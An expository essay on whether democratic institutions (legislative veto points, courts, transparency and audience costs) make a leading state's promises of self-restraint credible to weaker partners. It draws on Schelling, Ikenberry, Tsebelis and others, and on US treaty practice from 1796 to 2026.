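# Democratic institutions as a source of credible self-restraint by leading states

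## The commitment problem of a leading state

Self-restraint is a leading state's acceptance of limits on the use of its own power. A leading state is the most powerful state in an international order, and its partners could not stop it by force if it broke its promises. Its self-restraint is credible when those partners have reason to expect it to last. This credibility matters most to weaker partners that give up something, such as arms, bargaining leverage or economic independence, in reliance on the leading state's promise not to exploit them. Some political scientists argue that an open democracy can make such a promise believable because its legislature, courts, press and voters make it harder to break. Realists, who explain world politics by the distribution of power, tend to doubt that anything inside a strong state gives other states much protection.

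A commitment problem arises when two parties strike a bargain that the stronger will later gain by breaking, and nothing will prevent it from doing so. Both may sincerely want the bargain to hold, yet the weaker may still not believe that it will. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) gave the example of a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but needs him to stay silent. Both men would be better off if the prisoner could bind himself to silence, but he may find no way to do so, and his word alone gives little assurance, however honestly he gives it. Schelling argued that a bargain needs a binding promise wherever it leaves someone an incentive to cheat.

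States of roughly equal strength can retaliate if one of them breaks an agreement. A weaker partner has little ability to retaliate, and signing an agreement often reduces it further. A country that disbands its army in return for protection, for example, gives up its main means of resisting if the protection turns into control. The leading state's promise also has to hold after the government that made it leaves office, because the next government will have the same power but may not have the same intentions.

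### Dominate, abandon or build

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000) studies the settlements that follow great wars, when this problem is most acute. A war that destroys the old order leaves the winner suddenly much more powerful than other states, with three broad choices. It can dominate them, using its strength to prevail in every later dispute over who gets what. It can abandon them and go home. Or it can try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that they accept. The third choice works only if the weaker and defeated states join, and they will hesitate for fear that the victor will then dominate or abandon them.

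Both fears were real after 1945, sometimes in the same capitals. The diplomat Oliver Franks recalled that when the American secretary of state George Marshall announced aid for Europe in June 1947, the first thought of the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, was that the Americans would not retreat into their own hemisphere as they had after the First World War. Ikenberry (2001) quotes Franks's recollection at length in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*.

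A leading state calms such fears, on this theory, by accepting institutions that "limit the returns to power". The idea comes from domestic constitutions. A party that loses an election accepts the result because the winners cannot use their term in office to make the victory permanent, so its losses are limited and temporary. Ikenberry thinks relations between states can acquire some of this character. The leading state gives up some of what it could take now, and in exchange the others commit themselves to an order that suits it and may still suit it after its lead has shrunk. He concedes that it is puzzling why either side would accept this bargain. The strong state restrains itself at the height of its strength, and the weak ones bind themselves to the state they have most reason to fear, when they could wait for its decline and get better terms.

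In his account, how far a victor can restrain itself through institutions depends on the size of the power gap and on whether the states are democracies. A wider gap gives the leading state more to offer and more room to trade present gains for later ones, and it gives weaker states more reason to want written restraints. Institutions between democracies are "stickier", in his word, so democracies can reassure one another in a way that autocracies cannot.

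Ikenberry tests this on three settlements. In 1815 Britain led, but a proposed general security guarantee failed, chiefly because the states involved could not make binding commitments. Russia's foreign policy, for example, depended on the eccentric convictions of Tsar Alexander I. In 1919 most of the Western powers were democracies and an institutional bargain was within reach. Ikenberry attributes its failure to Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness, clumsy use of American power and missed opportunities. In 1945 the power gap between the leading state and the others was wider than ever, and the main parties to the Western settlement were or became democracies. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the founding of the Bretton Woods economic institutions, the United Nations, NATO and its alliance with Japan.

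One clear success in three cases is thin support, especially when one of the failures has to be explained by personality. The Soviet threat could also explain the success, since it gave everyone in the Western camp a reason to stick together. Ikenberry grants that the Cold War makes the effect of the institutions hard to measure before 1989, and he rests much of his case on the years after, when the alliances outlasted the Soviet threat. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, a review of the book, Randall Schweller (2001) praised it as a first step but doubted its central new claim, that interlocking institutions effectively limit a dominant state's power. Ikenberry himself notes that the United States tried to lock other states in while leaving itself as free as it could.

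### The partner's arithmetic

The disagreement is easier to pin down with a small model. Suppose a weaker partner has two options. It can sign, giving up its alternatives, or it can hedge, keeping some arms, some other friends and some industry of its own while getting less from the leading state. Let V be the value to the partner of a deal that the leading state keeps, L the loss if the leading state breaks it after the partner has given up its alternatives, H the value of hedging, and p the chance of betrayal as the partner judges it. The partner signs if

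(1 − p)V − pL ≥ H.

Gathering the terms in p gives V − p(V + L) ≥ H, so the highest chance of betrayal that the partner can tolerate is

(V − H) / (V + L).

If a partner gains 10 (V) from a kept deal, loses 30 (L) from a broken one and gets 2 (H) from hedging, the highest risk of betrayal it will accept is 8/40, or 0.2. Although a kept deal is worth five times as much to it as hedging, the partner will refuse unless it thinks the leading state is at least 80 per cent likely to keep its word. Most of that caution comes from the size of the possible loss. If the partner could hold something back and limit its loss to 10, it could tolerate a risk of 0.4. If it stood to lose 70, it could tolerate only 0.1.

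The 0.2 limit applies to the whole life of the deal, so it is stricter than it looks. Spread evenly over twenty years, or five American presidential terms, it allows a risk of about 4.4 per cent per term. No foreign ministry works with such numbers and the units are arbitrary, but the proportions apply to real cases. When a state gives up something it cannot quickly rebuild, moderate confidence in the other side is not enough.

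The leading state breaks the deal when it would gain more than it would lose. The gain varies with crises, new technologies and changes of government. The losses include harm from the partner's response, damage to later dealings with other states, and any penalty the leading state's own leaders face at home. The partner's p is its guess at how likely the gain is to exceed the losses at some point while the deal lasts. A much stronger state has little to fear from the partner's response, so its restraint depends almost entirely on the other losses.

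The power gap affects several of these quantities at once, and not all of the changes make the partner more willing to sign. A wider gap raises V, because the leading state can offer more, but it also raises L and makes betrayal less damaging to the leading state. Most important, it can make the partner's alternative much worse. If hedging means standing alone in a dangerous region, H may be negative. At H = −10, with V and L as before, the threshold rises to 20/40, so the partner will sign at even odds of betrayal without having come to trust the leading state.

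For this reason, allies' joining and staying is weak evidence for the democratic argument. In his 2001 article, Ikenberry distinguishes three ways a dominant state can hold an order together: coercion that weaker states would escape if they could, services useful enough that they do not want to leave, and institutions that really restrain the dominant state. In the model, these orders rest on a low H, a high V and a low p, respectively. The three can look alike from outside for decades. The realist William Wohlforth attributed the lack of resistance to the United States after the Cold War to a power gap too wide for any coalition to challenge, which is a claim about H. Kenneth Waltz, also a realist, expected resistance in time because he thought a state with no equal is unrestrained and weaker states eventually unite against it.

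Ikenberry's later work complicates the first of his two variables. In *After Victory*, a wide power gap makes a restrained order easier to build. In *Power and liberal order* (Ikenberry, 2005), the unrivalled position of the United States has become one of the two main threats to that order, because it makes American power worrisome to others and makes it easier for Washington to go its own way. Both claims can be true if a wide gap helps a leading state strike the bargain and later tempts it to leave. In that case, the restraint has to come from the other variable, democracy.

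### Tying one's own hands

Schelling's general idea helps explain how a state's internal arrangements could restrain it for the benefit of outsiders. A party can gain the power to make a promise by accepting a way for others to hurt it. Law textbooks, for example, list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. Nobody would lend to a company or sign a contract with it if they could not take it to court. Schelling also suggested that defence treaties between strong and weak nations might serve to rid the strong one of "an embarrassing freedom of choice".

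Most of his essay concerns self-binding as a way to drive a harder bargain, which is easy to confuse with its use in making concessions credible. He notes that American negotiators cannot give way when Congress has fixed their authority by law, and that their foreign counterparts can see this. The same constraint can make a concession hard to withdraw once Congress has approved it. Self-binding does not inherently favour the weaker side.

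The standard historical example is the Stuart kings of England, who used threats to obtain loans and repaid them when it suited them. In 1617 James I raised almost £100,000 in London at 10 per cent for one year, paid the first year's interest, refused to return the principal and made the lenders renew; they waited until 1628 for their money. Chief justices who ruled against the Crown lost their posts. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that the wish to borrow again failed to keep the kings honest because a ruler at war, with his throne in danger, cares little about his credit ten years on. In the terms of the model, an emergency raises the gain from breaking a promise and shrinks the reputational part of the penalty, so reputation is weakest as a safeguard when a partner may need it most.

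After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which replaced James II with William and Mary, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament controlled new taxes and could audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, roughly 40 per cent of national output, while interest rates on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s. North and Weingast infer that lenders thought the risk had fallen, since they offered far more money at lower rates. They also argue that the rules alone did not achieve this, because a settlement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties have reasons to abide by it afterwards. The Crown had reason to comply because Parliament's side had already removed two kings and could plausibly remove a third,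 and because Parliament gave William enough revenue to fight France without seizing anyone's wealth.

Historians have contested this story. Gary Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, reports the main objections: the important reforms came gradually before 1688, and neither interest rates nor the protection of property improved sharply just after it. The 14 per cent interest on the first big loans is consistent with the second objection. Cox still argues that 1688 was important, but because of a different set of constitutional reforms. In an earlier article, Cox (2011) argued that the settlement worked mainly by holding royal advisers responsible for the consequences of the Crown's policies. If he is right, the power to punish ministers did more for England's credit than the power to hold the king to each promise.

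Foreign partners should be cautious about relying on a leading state's domestic institutions to enforce its promises. In North and Weingast's account, the English Parliament represented people with wealth to protect, who could vote down a default that would hurt them. Foreign governments have no vote in a leading state's legislature. Schelling distinguishes a promise, which only its recipient can waive, from a commitment held by a third party, which that party can waive. Domestic institutions are third parties of this kind. If a legislature shares in the gain from a breach, it can release the executive from the commitment without the foreign partner having a say. The English mechanism therefore extends to foreign promises only where some domestic group would lose from a breach and has the power to block it.

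### Four claims about democracies

The case for democratic self-restraint, as it applies to foreign partners, rests on four claims, each relevant to a different part of a partner's calculations.

A democratic executive who wants to leave an agreement may have to get past a veto point, a stage in the decision where an institution can stop it. Veto points can lower p, the probability that the state leaves. If a president would want to leave at some point with a probability of one half, and Congress would block the attempt three times in five, p falls from 0.5 to 0.2, just low enough for the partner in the example to sign. Peter Cowhey and Lisa Martin are the political scientists most associated with this argument about legislatures. The argument depends on the veto player, the actor who holds the blocking power, wanting something different from the executive, and a large enough national gain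 from leaving may persuade them both.

Courts can enforce the promise by ordering the government to perform or pay compensation, which reduces L, the foreign partner's loss if the government breaks the deal. In the example, an award of 20 against a loss of 30 raises the tolerable risk from 0.2 to 0.4, even if the government is no more honest than before. The award also reduces the government's gain from breaking the deal, which should lower p, the probability that it does so. Both effects require that foreigners can sue and that the executive obeys the judgment.

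Transparency lets outsiders follow what a government is deciding and whether it is keeping its word. This makes the partner's estimate of p more accurate, which helps a trustworthy leading state and hurts an untrustworthy one. It also reduces L, since a partner that sees a breach coming can start rebuilding its alternatives. Ikenberry adds that an open political system gives foreign governments "voice opportunities", chances to influence a decision before Washington takes it. Such influence affects p itself, not just the partner's estimate of it. Ikenberry and Daniel Deudney have made this openness central to their explanation of why allies accepted American leadership.

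Voters punish a leader who breaks a public commitment. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost, and it makes breaking the commitment less attractive. Schelling noted that the device works only if neither the pledge nor the outcome is kept secret from the public. He also remarked that democratic and totalitarian governments may differ in their ability to bind themselves through public opinion, but he did not say by how much or in which direction. Voters must also object to the breach. If it brings them cheaper goods or a feeling of safety, they may reward it, and public opinion then makes the commitment easier to break.

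## Legislatures and the power to leave an agreement

The claim that veto points make promises last has the most precise theory behind it. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the theory to compare political systems as different as those of Greece, the United States and the European Union, and foreign promises were a side issue for him. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) defines a veto player as an individual or collective decision-maker whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. A new law needs only parliament's agreement in Greece, but in the United States it needs that of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of both houses override the president.

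*Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) defines the "winset" as the set of alternatives that every veto player prefers to the status quo. If the winset is empty, nothing changes, however strongly one player wants change. Large changes become harder as the players grow more numerous, as their aims move further apart and as each becomes more united internally. Tsebelis takes no view on whether this is good, since that depends on whether one likes the status quo. A foreign partner that already holds a promise from a leading state likes the status quo, so it should want as many obstacles as possible to that state's government leaving the agreement.

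### An agreement on a line

In this example, American policy towards a weaker partner is a point on a line, where higher numbers mean more freedom for the United States. Having no agreement is at 9, and an existing agreement, which ties the United States fairly closely, is at 3. The president's ideal point is 9, the House's is 5 and the Senate's is 2, and each wants policy as close as possible to its own ideal.

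The agreement sits at 3 on a scale where higher numbers mean looser terms. The president prefers 9, so he would accept any loosening, including ending the agreement. The House prefers 5 and would accept anything between 3 and 7. The Senate prefers 2 and would accept only points between 1 and 3, where the agreement is tighter. The president and the House could settle on 5, but the Senate would refuse. If the Senate proposed 2, the other two would refuse. No change is acceptable to all three, so the agreement stays at 3 although two of them want to weaken it.

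Removing the House's veto would leave the agreement just as safe, because the House's ideal lies between the other two and it would never object to a change that both the Senate and the president accepted. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". Counting institutions therefore overstates the partner's protection. The partner needs one veto player that wants the agreement to be at least as strict as it is now. If an election moved the Senate's ideal from 2 to 6, the Senate would accept anything between 3 and 9. All three players would still hold vetoes, but none would block a change up to 7, and a president who could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would get just under 7.

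With the original ideals, a president who can withdraw on his own moves policy from 3 to 9. The House's distance from its ideal grows from 2 to 4, and the Senate's from 1 to 7. Both would like the agreement back, but the vetoes that protected it now block its return, because a new agreement needs a president to negotiate and ratify it, and this president already has exactly the policy he wants.

A partner should count the actors who can veto a state's exit from an agreement. The number of signatures and votes needed to make the agreement may tell the partner little. Cox notes in *Marketing Sovereign Promises* that England's lenders were protected after 1688 because the Crown could not revise its commitments without the Commons and the Lords. A government may also look for a procedure with fewer vetoes, as happened in France under President François Mitterrand. A right-wing parliamentary majority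 tried to pass measures as government ordinances, which needed his signature. When he refused to sign, the majority passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

The House has 435 members, and different majorities can form on different questions, so Tsebelis expects that small changes may pass even where a single person in the House's position would block them. He uses this to explain why Bill Clinton's ambitious health plan failed in Congress while modest reforms later passed. Vetoes therefore protect a promise to a foreign partner better against outright repeal than against a series of small changes that weaken it.

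### Cowhey on two great powers, Martin on legislatures

Peter Cowhey applied similar reasoning to foreign policy before Tsebelis set out his theory. Cowhey (1993), in *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, observes that few countries will give more than token support to a body like NATO unless the great powers can credibly commit themselves to it. He argues that domestic politics may hold leaders to their word even when nothing abroad compels them, depending on how the electoral system rewards politicians, how the constitution divides power, and how much outsiders can see.

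His central claim about the United States is that a major reversal of a multilateral commitment requires a change of party in both the White House and the congressional majority, because laws and treaties contain many of the critical commitments. The late 1940s fit this claim well. Harry Truman, a Democrat, needed Republican votes, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg negotiated the terms on which the Midwestern Republicans would support American commitments abroad. By 1948 thirty of the fifty-one Republican senators reliably backed Truman's policies. In 1952 the Republicans chose Dwight Eisenhower, a firm multilateralist, over the sceptical Robert Taft as their presidential candidate, so the commitments survived the change of party in 1953.

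Congress wanted concessions in return for its consent. Vandenberg presented NATO as an organisation of "mutual aid and self help" so that Congress would not see it as one-sided. The Bretton Woods negotiators weakened the International Monetary Fund's power to supervise national economic policies. The Marshall Plan got its own temporary office outside the State Department, under a car-company executive from Indiana who had to keep the programme from harming Midwestern industry. Cowhey thinks this last arrangement made the plan more credible, which is sensible because a programme that suits the legislature is less likely to lose its funding.

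The Liberal Democratic Party had controlled Japan's lower house since 1955, but Cowhey's analysis of how its members won their seats suggests that this did not guarantee continuity. Foreign policy and defence were among the worst specialties for a politician seeking a safe seat, because they brought in little campaign money. Roughly two hundred of the party's legislators actively supported the farm lobby, and prime ministers had neither the staff nor the time in office to do much about it. Leaders in such a system gain little at home by keeping a broad international promise.

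Japan's Liberal Democratic Party pledged to hold defence spending to 1 per cent of national output, which Cowhey describes as a political invention for limiting the party's own options. A cabinet adopted the limit in 1976, and a later cabinet of the same party exceeded it in the 1987 budget. Because the party had set the limit alone, it did not need anyone else's agreement to drop it.

Cowhey concedes that his two cases cannot show how much domestic politics matters relative to international pressure. The American case has the same weakness as Ikenberry's. Truman's officials won over Republican leaders by linking aid for Europe to the fight against communism, and a common enemy would have pushed both parties the same way under almost any constitution.

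In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), Lisa Martin applied the argument to a wider set of cases. According to a review by Alm and Burkhart, she tested four propositions: that legislatures secure a firmer role in foreign policy when they disagree with the executive, that executives cannot escape legislative influence by choosing a different procedure, that formal legislative participation makes a state's promises more credible, and that it therefore produces more cooperation. Martin's main idea is that legislative influence shows at the implementation stage, when a government needs laws and money to do what it has promised. A legislature that seems passive during negotiations may still have shaped them, because the negotiators know what it will refuse.

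Martin first used regression analysis to compare American treaties with executive agreements, and found evidence against the common view that presidents choose executive agreements to avoid the Senate. On economic sanctions, she found that Congress takes a more formal role when control of government is divided between the parties, and that its involvement made American commitments to sanctions more credible and won more cooperation from other countries. In her history of American food aid to countries including Egypt and India, attempts to use the aid in ways that needed a long-term commitment failed without congressional support. In Europe, she found that states whose parliaments were involved early in negotiations, especially Denmark, had a better record of implementing the resulting laws.

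Alm and Burkhart admired the food-aid and Danish chapters most. They regretted that Martin relied largely on other researchers' data, and they found her treatment of statistical significance hard to follow. Another limit matters more for self-restraint. Food aid and European directives involve promises to act, and a government that needs the legislature in order to act has good reason to involve it early. Keeping a promise not to exploit a partner often requires no money or new law. Breaking it may not require them either, if the executive can already raise a tariff, refuse a licence or move troops. The legislature then has no natural point at which to object.

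### Four kinds of American promise

The United States makes promises to other countries in four main ways, and the rules for entering and leaving differ.

| Form | Who must agree at the start | Who can end it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | In practice the president alone; Congress claims a veto in the case of NATO | After the notice that the treaty requires, such as six months for the Open Skies Treaty or a year for NATO |
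| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and ordinary majorities of both houses, which often authorise it years in advance | Scholars dispute whether the president can act alone; only Congress can repeal a statute that carries it out | After the agreed notice, such as six months for the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico; the statute stays until repeal |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Any later president | After whatever notice the text requires |
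| Nonbinding arrangement | The president or a department acting for him | Any later president | At once |

The two-thirds rule makes the treaty the hardest form of agreement to conclude. In 1993 the Senate approved the North American Free Trade Agreement by 61 votes to 38, enough for a congressional-executive agreement but not for a treaty. Most congressional-executive agreements never face a vote on their own text. Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, cites a search by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, who found only a small number that Congress had approved after the negotiations; the others relied on authority that Congress had granted beforehand. This affects how vetoes are counted, because the Congress that consented may have left office decades before the partner signed.

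The differences shrink when a state leaves an agreement, and notice periods provide much of the remaining protection for its partner. Notice reduces L, the partner's loss from a breach, but only partly. A year is long enough to find another supplier of grain but far too short to rebuild an army. The nuclear deal with Iran offered no such protection. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. The American commitment was a political understanding that the Senate had never approved, and in May 2018 Donald Trump announced that the United States was leaving and would reimpose its sanctions.

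Nyarko notes Martin's observation that American allies have at times asked Washington to turn long-standing executive agreements into treaties, saying that the change would signal a long-term commitment. Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*, explains that the treaty procedure takes time and political effort, so a president who goes through it shows other states that he means to comply. This signal does not guarantee future compliance, since it reveals much less about his successors' intentions than about his own.

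### Do treaties last longer?

Nyarko tested whether an agreement's legal form affects how long it lasts, using a method that medical researchers use to track how long patients survive. According to his summary of the study, the sample was 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. He counted an agreement as ended if it disappeared from one edition to the next of the State Department's regular list of agreements in force. He accounted for the president who made the agreement, its subject, the partner country and whether one party controlled the whole government. Treaties outlasted comparable congressional-executive agreements, and he concluded that giving up the treaty would deprive American negotiators of a way to show how serious a promise is.

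He measured survival because compliance is hard to compare across fields. Breaking a tax treaty, for example, has little in common with breaking an arms treaty. But an agreement that a government ignores can still count as surviving for years.

In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2019) objects to the measure itself, arguing that Nyarko left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant the agreement to last. Many executive agreements are short by design. The United States made four successive agreements with Taiwan on the sale of surplus farm goods in little more than a decade, adjusting the products and quantities each time. In a study of when agreements end, these look like a string of failures, although the cooperation continued. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 also ran for a fixed term, because the exporters could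 not have settled on a permanent division of the market. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African states, whose production was growing fast, wanted flexibility. Later versions cut Brazil's share of the export quota from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent, and Koremenos thinks the agreement could hold only because its members knew they would be able to renegotiate.

She backed this with a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with uncertain conditions and to have a fixed term. She also pointed out that some treaties last because they require so little. For example, the United States has ratified several human rights treaties of unlimited duration that required hardly any change in its behaviour.

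Nyarko's finding may still be partly right, but her criticism weakens the inference a partner would most like to draw, that the treaty form itself makes a commitment last. Presidents choose the form, and if they use treaties for matters on which both parties agree and expect to keep agreeing, treaties will last longer even if the form restrains nobody. The legal scholar Edward Swaine raises the same suspicion in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* by asking why a knife-maker sells one kitchen knife for $2,000 and a similar one for $100.

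A promise that wins a two-thirds vote probably has broader support than one that does not, so later presidents are less likely to want to leave it. In the model, this lowers p, the partner's estimate of the chance of betrayal. But the vote does not protect the partner from a president who does want to leave.

### Leaving without Congress

The Constitution sets out how the United States enters a treaty but not how it leaves one. In 1798 Congress annulled the country's treaties with France by statute. During the twentieth century presidents increasingly ended treaties on their own. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), members of Congress challenged Jimmy Carter's termination of the defence treaty with Taiwan, and the Supreme Court threw out the case without deciding who holds the power to end a treaty.

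Later cases fit badly with Cowhey's rule that a reversal needs a change of party in both branches. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union in 1972 by 88 votes to 2. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, when Democrats controlled the Senate, and the treaty ended six months later. The Senate approved the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 1988 by 93 to 5, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019, when Democrats controlled the House. Cowhey allowed that treaties could weaken if Congress acquiesced, but when a president can withdraw alone, Congress acquiesces by doing nothing.

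To stop a withdrawal already under way, Congress has to pass a law. A president who wants to leave will veto it, so the treaty's defenders need two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. If leaving required the Senate's consent by the same margin as joining, supporters of withdrawal would need the two-thirds majority instead, and 34 senators could keep the United States in.

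Lawyers disagree about whether an agreement's form affects a president's power to withdraw from it without Congress. Hathaway argues that a president will generally find it harder to withdraw alone from a congressional-executive agreement than from a treaty, which reverses the usual ranking. The legal scholar Curtis Bradley disputes the legal basis for this claim. Koremenos and the legal scholar Jean Galbraith point out, as Nyarko also reports, that many agreements of either form contain a withdrawal clause that any president can lawfully use. In Koremenos's sample, 70 per cent had one. Even if Hathaway is right, the protection covers mainly what the statute itself provides, such as a tariff rate or a legal remedy, and does little for a promise that no statute carries out.

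Congress and the Trump administration clashed directly over the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Many European allies valued the flights over Russia. In the defence act for 2020, Congress required the secretaries of defence and state to notify it at least 120 days before the United States gave notice of withdrawal. The administration gave notice in May 2020 without first notifying Congress as the act required. That September the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, concluded that the requirement was unconstitutional because it interfered with the president's exclusive authority over the execution of treaties, including withdrawal.

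The argument has some force. A notice of withdrawal is a diplomatic message, and the president speaks for the country abroad. Presidents have also ended treaties alone often enough for the practice to look settled. But a treaty is part of the law of the land, and most past withdrawals took place while Congress was silent, so they are weak evidence of what happens when it has legislated. The opinion is also the executive's judgment of its own powers. It still guides government lawyers until a court or a later administration rejects it. The withdrawal took effect in November 2020.

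Congress went further for NATO. Section 1250A of the defence act for 2024 forbids the president to suspend, terminate, denounce or withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. It bars the use of federal money to support a withdrawal that breaks this rule and requires the president to notify Congress at least 180 days before taking any of these steps. Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator and later Trump's secretary of state, sponsored the measure with the Democrat Tim Kaine.

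In veto-player terms, the statute restores the constraint that unilateral withdrawal removed, but the 2020 opinion suggests how a president might contest it. If the executive's lawyers believe Congress may not impose a 120-day wait, they are unlikely to accept that it can block withdrawal altogether. The treaty's own procedure would not prevent withdrawal either. A member leaves one year after notifying the government of the United States, which keeps the treaty's records, so an American president would be notifying his own administration. A court challenge would need a plaintiff with the right to sue. The ban on spending may be the stronger part of the statute because it applies to the officials who must approve the money, though they too would take their legal advice from the executive.

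Trump's second term has so far supported the executive's view. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization (WHO). When Congress authorised WHO membership in 1948, it required a year's notice and full payment of the current year's dues for any withdrawal. The WHO withdrawal took effect in January 2026 with dues still unpaid.

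In January 2026 Donald Trump directed his government to leave 66 international bodies and agreements, including the 1992 United Nations climate convention, which the Senate had approved. He did not ask Congress to vote. The Paris agreement, which Congress never approved, is the clearest example of American membership changing with the president. Barack Obama joined it in 2016, Trump left in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021 and Trump left again in 2026. Galbraith has argued that a president could also rejoin a treaty under the Senate's original consent, in which case presidents could repeatedly leave and rejoin the climate convention too.

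A president can also break a promise without leaving the agreement that contains it, and a legislature's veto on withdrawal does not prevent this. In March 2025 Trump imposed emergency tariffs of 25 per cent on most goods from Canada and Mexico, his partners in a trade agreement that he had signed and Congress had approved. He gave no notice of withdrawal, and within days he exempted goods that met the agreement's rules. NATO's founding treaty gives a president even more discretion, since it obliges each member to help an ally under attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary".

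Congress used the defence act for 2026 to restrict cuts that would leave fewer than 76,000 troops in Europe for more than 45 days. The administration can still make the cuts if it certifies that they serve the national interest and that it has consulted the allies. Because the executive makes this certification itself, the act can delay cuts and require an explanation but gives Congress no veto.

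### The price of vetoes on entry

Veto points also stop states from making promises. The best-known case is the US Senate's rejection of membership in the League of Nations, whose founding document was part of the Treaty of Versailles. In the final vote, in March 1920, 49 senators supported the treaty and 35 opposed it, seven short of the required two-thirds. This version included reservations drafted under Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of which said that the United States had no duty to defend another member unless Congress decided so in each case. President Woodrow Wilson told Democrats to reject it, and 23 of them voted against it with 12 senators who wanted no League at all. Earlier accounts blame Wilson's stubbornness for the defeat, and the voting supports them, but the two-thirds rule also mattered because a majority had voted in favor.

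France suffered from a related failure. Its prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, had given up his demand to detach the Rhineland from Germany in return for American and British guarantees against a German attack. The U.S. Senate never voted on the American guarantee, and the British one, which depended on it, lapsed. France had made its concession relying on a president who could not secure his legislature's approval. A state negotiating with a government that has many veto players needs to withhold its own concessions until the last of them has agreed.

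Such open defeats are rare. Yoo (*Laws as treaties?*, 2001) counts only two significant treaties in the twentieth century that a president wanted and the Senate rejected, Versailles and the nuclear test ban in 1999. This count understates Senate opposition, because presidents hold back treaties they expect the Senate to reject. Carter asked the Senate to set aside an arms treaty with the Soviet Union in 1980 after the invasion of Afghanistan, and Clinton never submitted the Kyoto protocol on climate change.

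In *Vetoing Co-operation* (2007), Edward Mansfield, Helen Milner and Jon Pevehouse studied preferential trade agreements formed since the Second World War. Members of these agreements give one another better terms than they give outsiders. Holding other political and economic influences constant, they found that a country with more veto players was less likely to enter one. Kiesow Cortez, in *Domestic Institutions and the Political Economy of International Agreements*, cites earlier work by Mansfield and colleagues that found democracies more likely than other states to form such agreements. Being a democracy is therefore distinct from having many veto players, and the two seem to have opposite effects on whether a country enters a preferential trade agreement.

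European integration shows how much a voting rule can matter. Tsebelis notes that every government was a veto player while the member states decided by unanimity. After the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, they passed hundreds of measures and completed the single market within five years. The change made new commitments easier to adopt and, by the same logic, existing ones easier to amend.

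However, a state can set different rules for entering and leaving an agreement. Since 1974 Congress has at times agreed in advance to vote on a finished trade agreement without amending it, which spares foreign negotiators a second round of demands. This makes it easier to enter an agreement but no harder to leave. Section 1250A makes it harder to leave NATO, which the United States joined in 1949, by adding vetoes on withdrawal. A partner would benefit most from having both kinds of rule, but it would still depend on the president's willingness to obey the limits on withdrawal.

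## Courts as enforcers of promises to foreigners

Congress can rarely stop a president who is determined to break a promise, because it needs a supermajority to pass a law over his veto. But a single plaintiff with a good case can take the government to court, before judges who hold office for life.

A foreign state benefits from court enforcement of a promise only if five conditions hold. The promise must be law inside the United States, so that judges can apply it. Someone must have standing, the legal right to bring that particular case. The judges must accept that the question is theirs to decide. They must be able to order a remedy that repairs the harm, and the executive must obey the order.

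If each of the five conditions held 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together about a third of the time. In the earlier example, a certain award of 20 against a loss of 30 doubled the risk of betrayal that the partner could tolerate, from 0.2 to 0.4. A one-in-three chance of that award would raise it only to about 0.24.

### Promises that are not law at home

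The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, and American judges have enforced some of them for foreigners since the 1790s. Virginia had let its citizens discharge debts to British merchants by paying the state in depreciated paper money. In *Ware v. Hylton* (1796) the Supreme Court held that the peace treaty with Britain overrode the Virginia law, so the merchants could still collect. In *United States v. Rauscher* (1886) it enforced a treaty against the federal government. Britain had handed over a ship's officer to face a murder charge, but American prosecutors had tried him for a lesser offence, which the Court ruled the extradition treaty did not allow.

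Both treaties were self-executing, meaning that judges could apply their rules without further legislation from Congress. A treaty that is not self-executing binds the United States in international law, but American courts cannot enforce it until Congress passes a statute to carry it out.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows how this can harm a partner. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for his part in the murder of two girls. The police had not told him of his right under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations to have the Mexican consulate informed of his arrest. Mexico took the United States to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2004 that American courts must review the cases of 51 Mexicans, including his. President George W. Bush directed the state courts to comply.

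The Texas courts refused, and the Supreme Court upheld them by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the United States had an international obligation. But he read the United Nations Charter, in which each member "undertakes" to comply with the international court's decisions, as a commitment to future political action that judges could not enforce. Bush could not make the obligation enforceable himself, because only Congress can turn such a treaty into domestic law. Congress did not act in time, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, counted about 70 other treaties with similar clauses on the international court.

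Here the president wanted to keep the promise, but independent judges stopped him to protect Congress's power to make law and a state's control of its own criminal courts. Mexico's interest in the outcome did not change their analysis.

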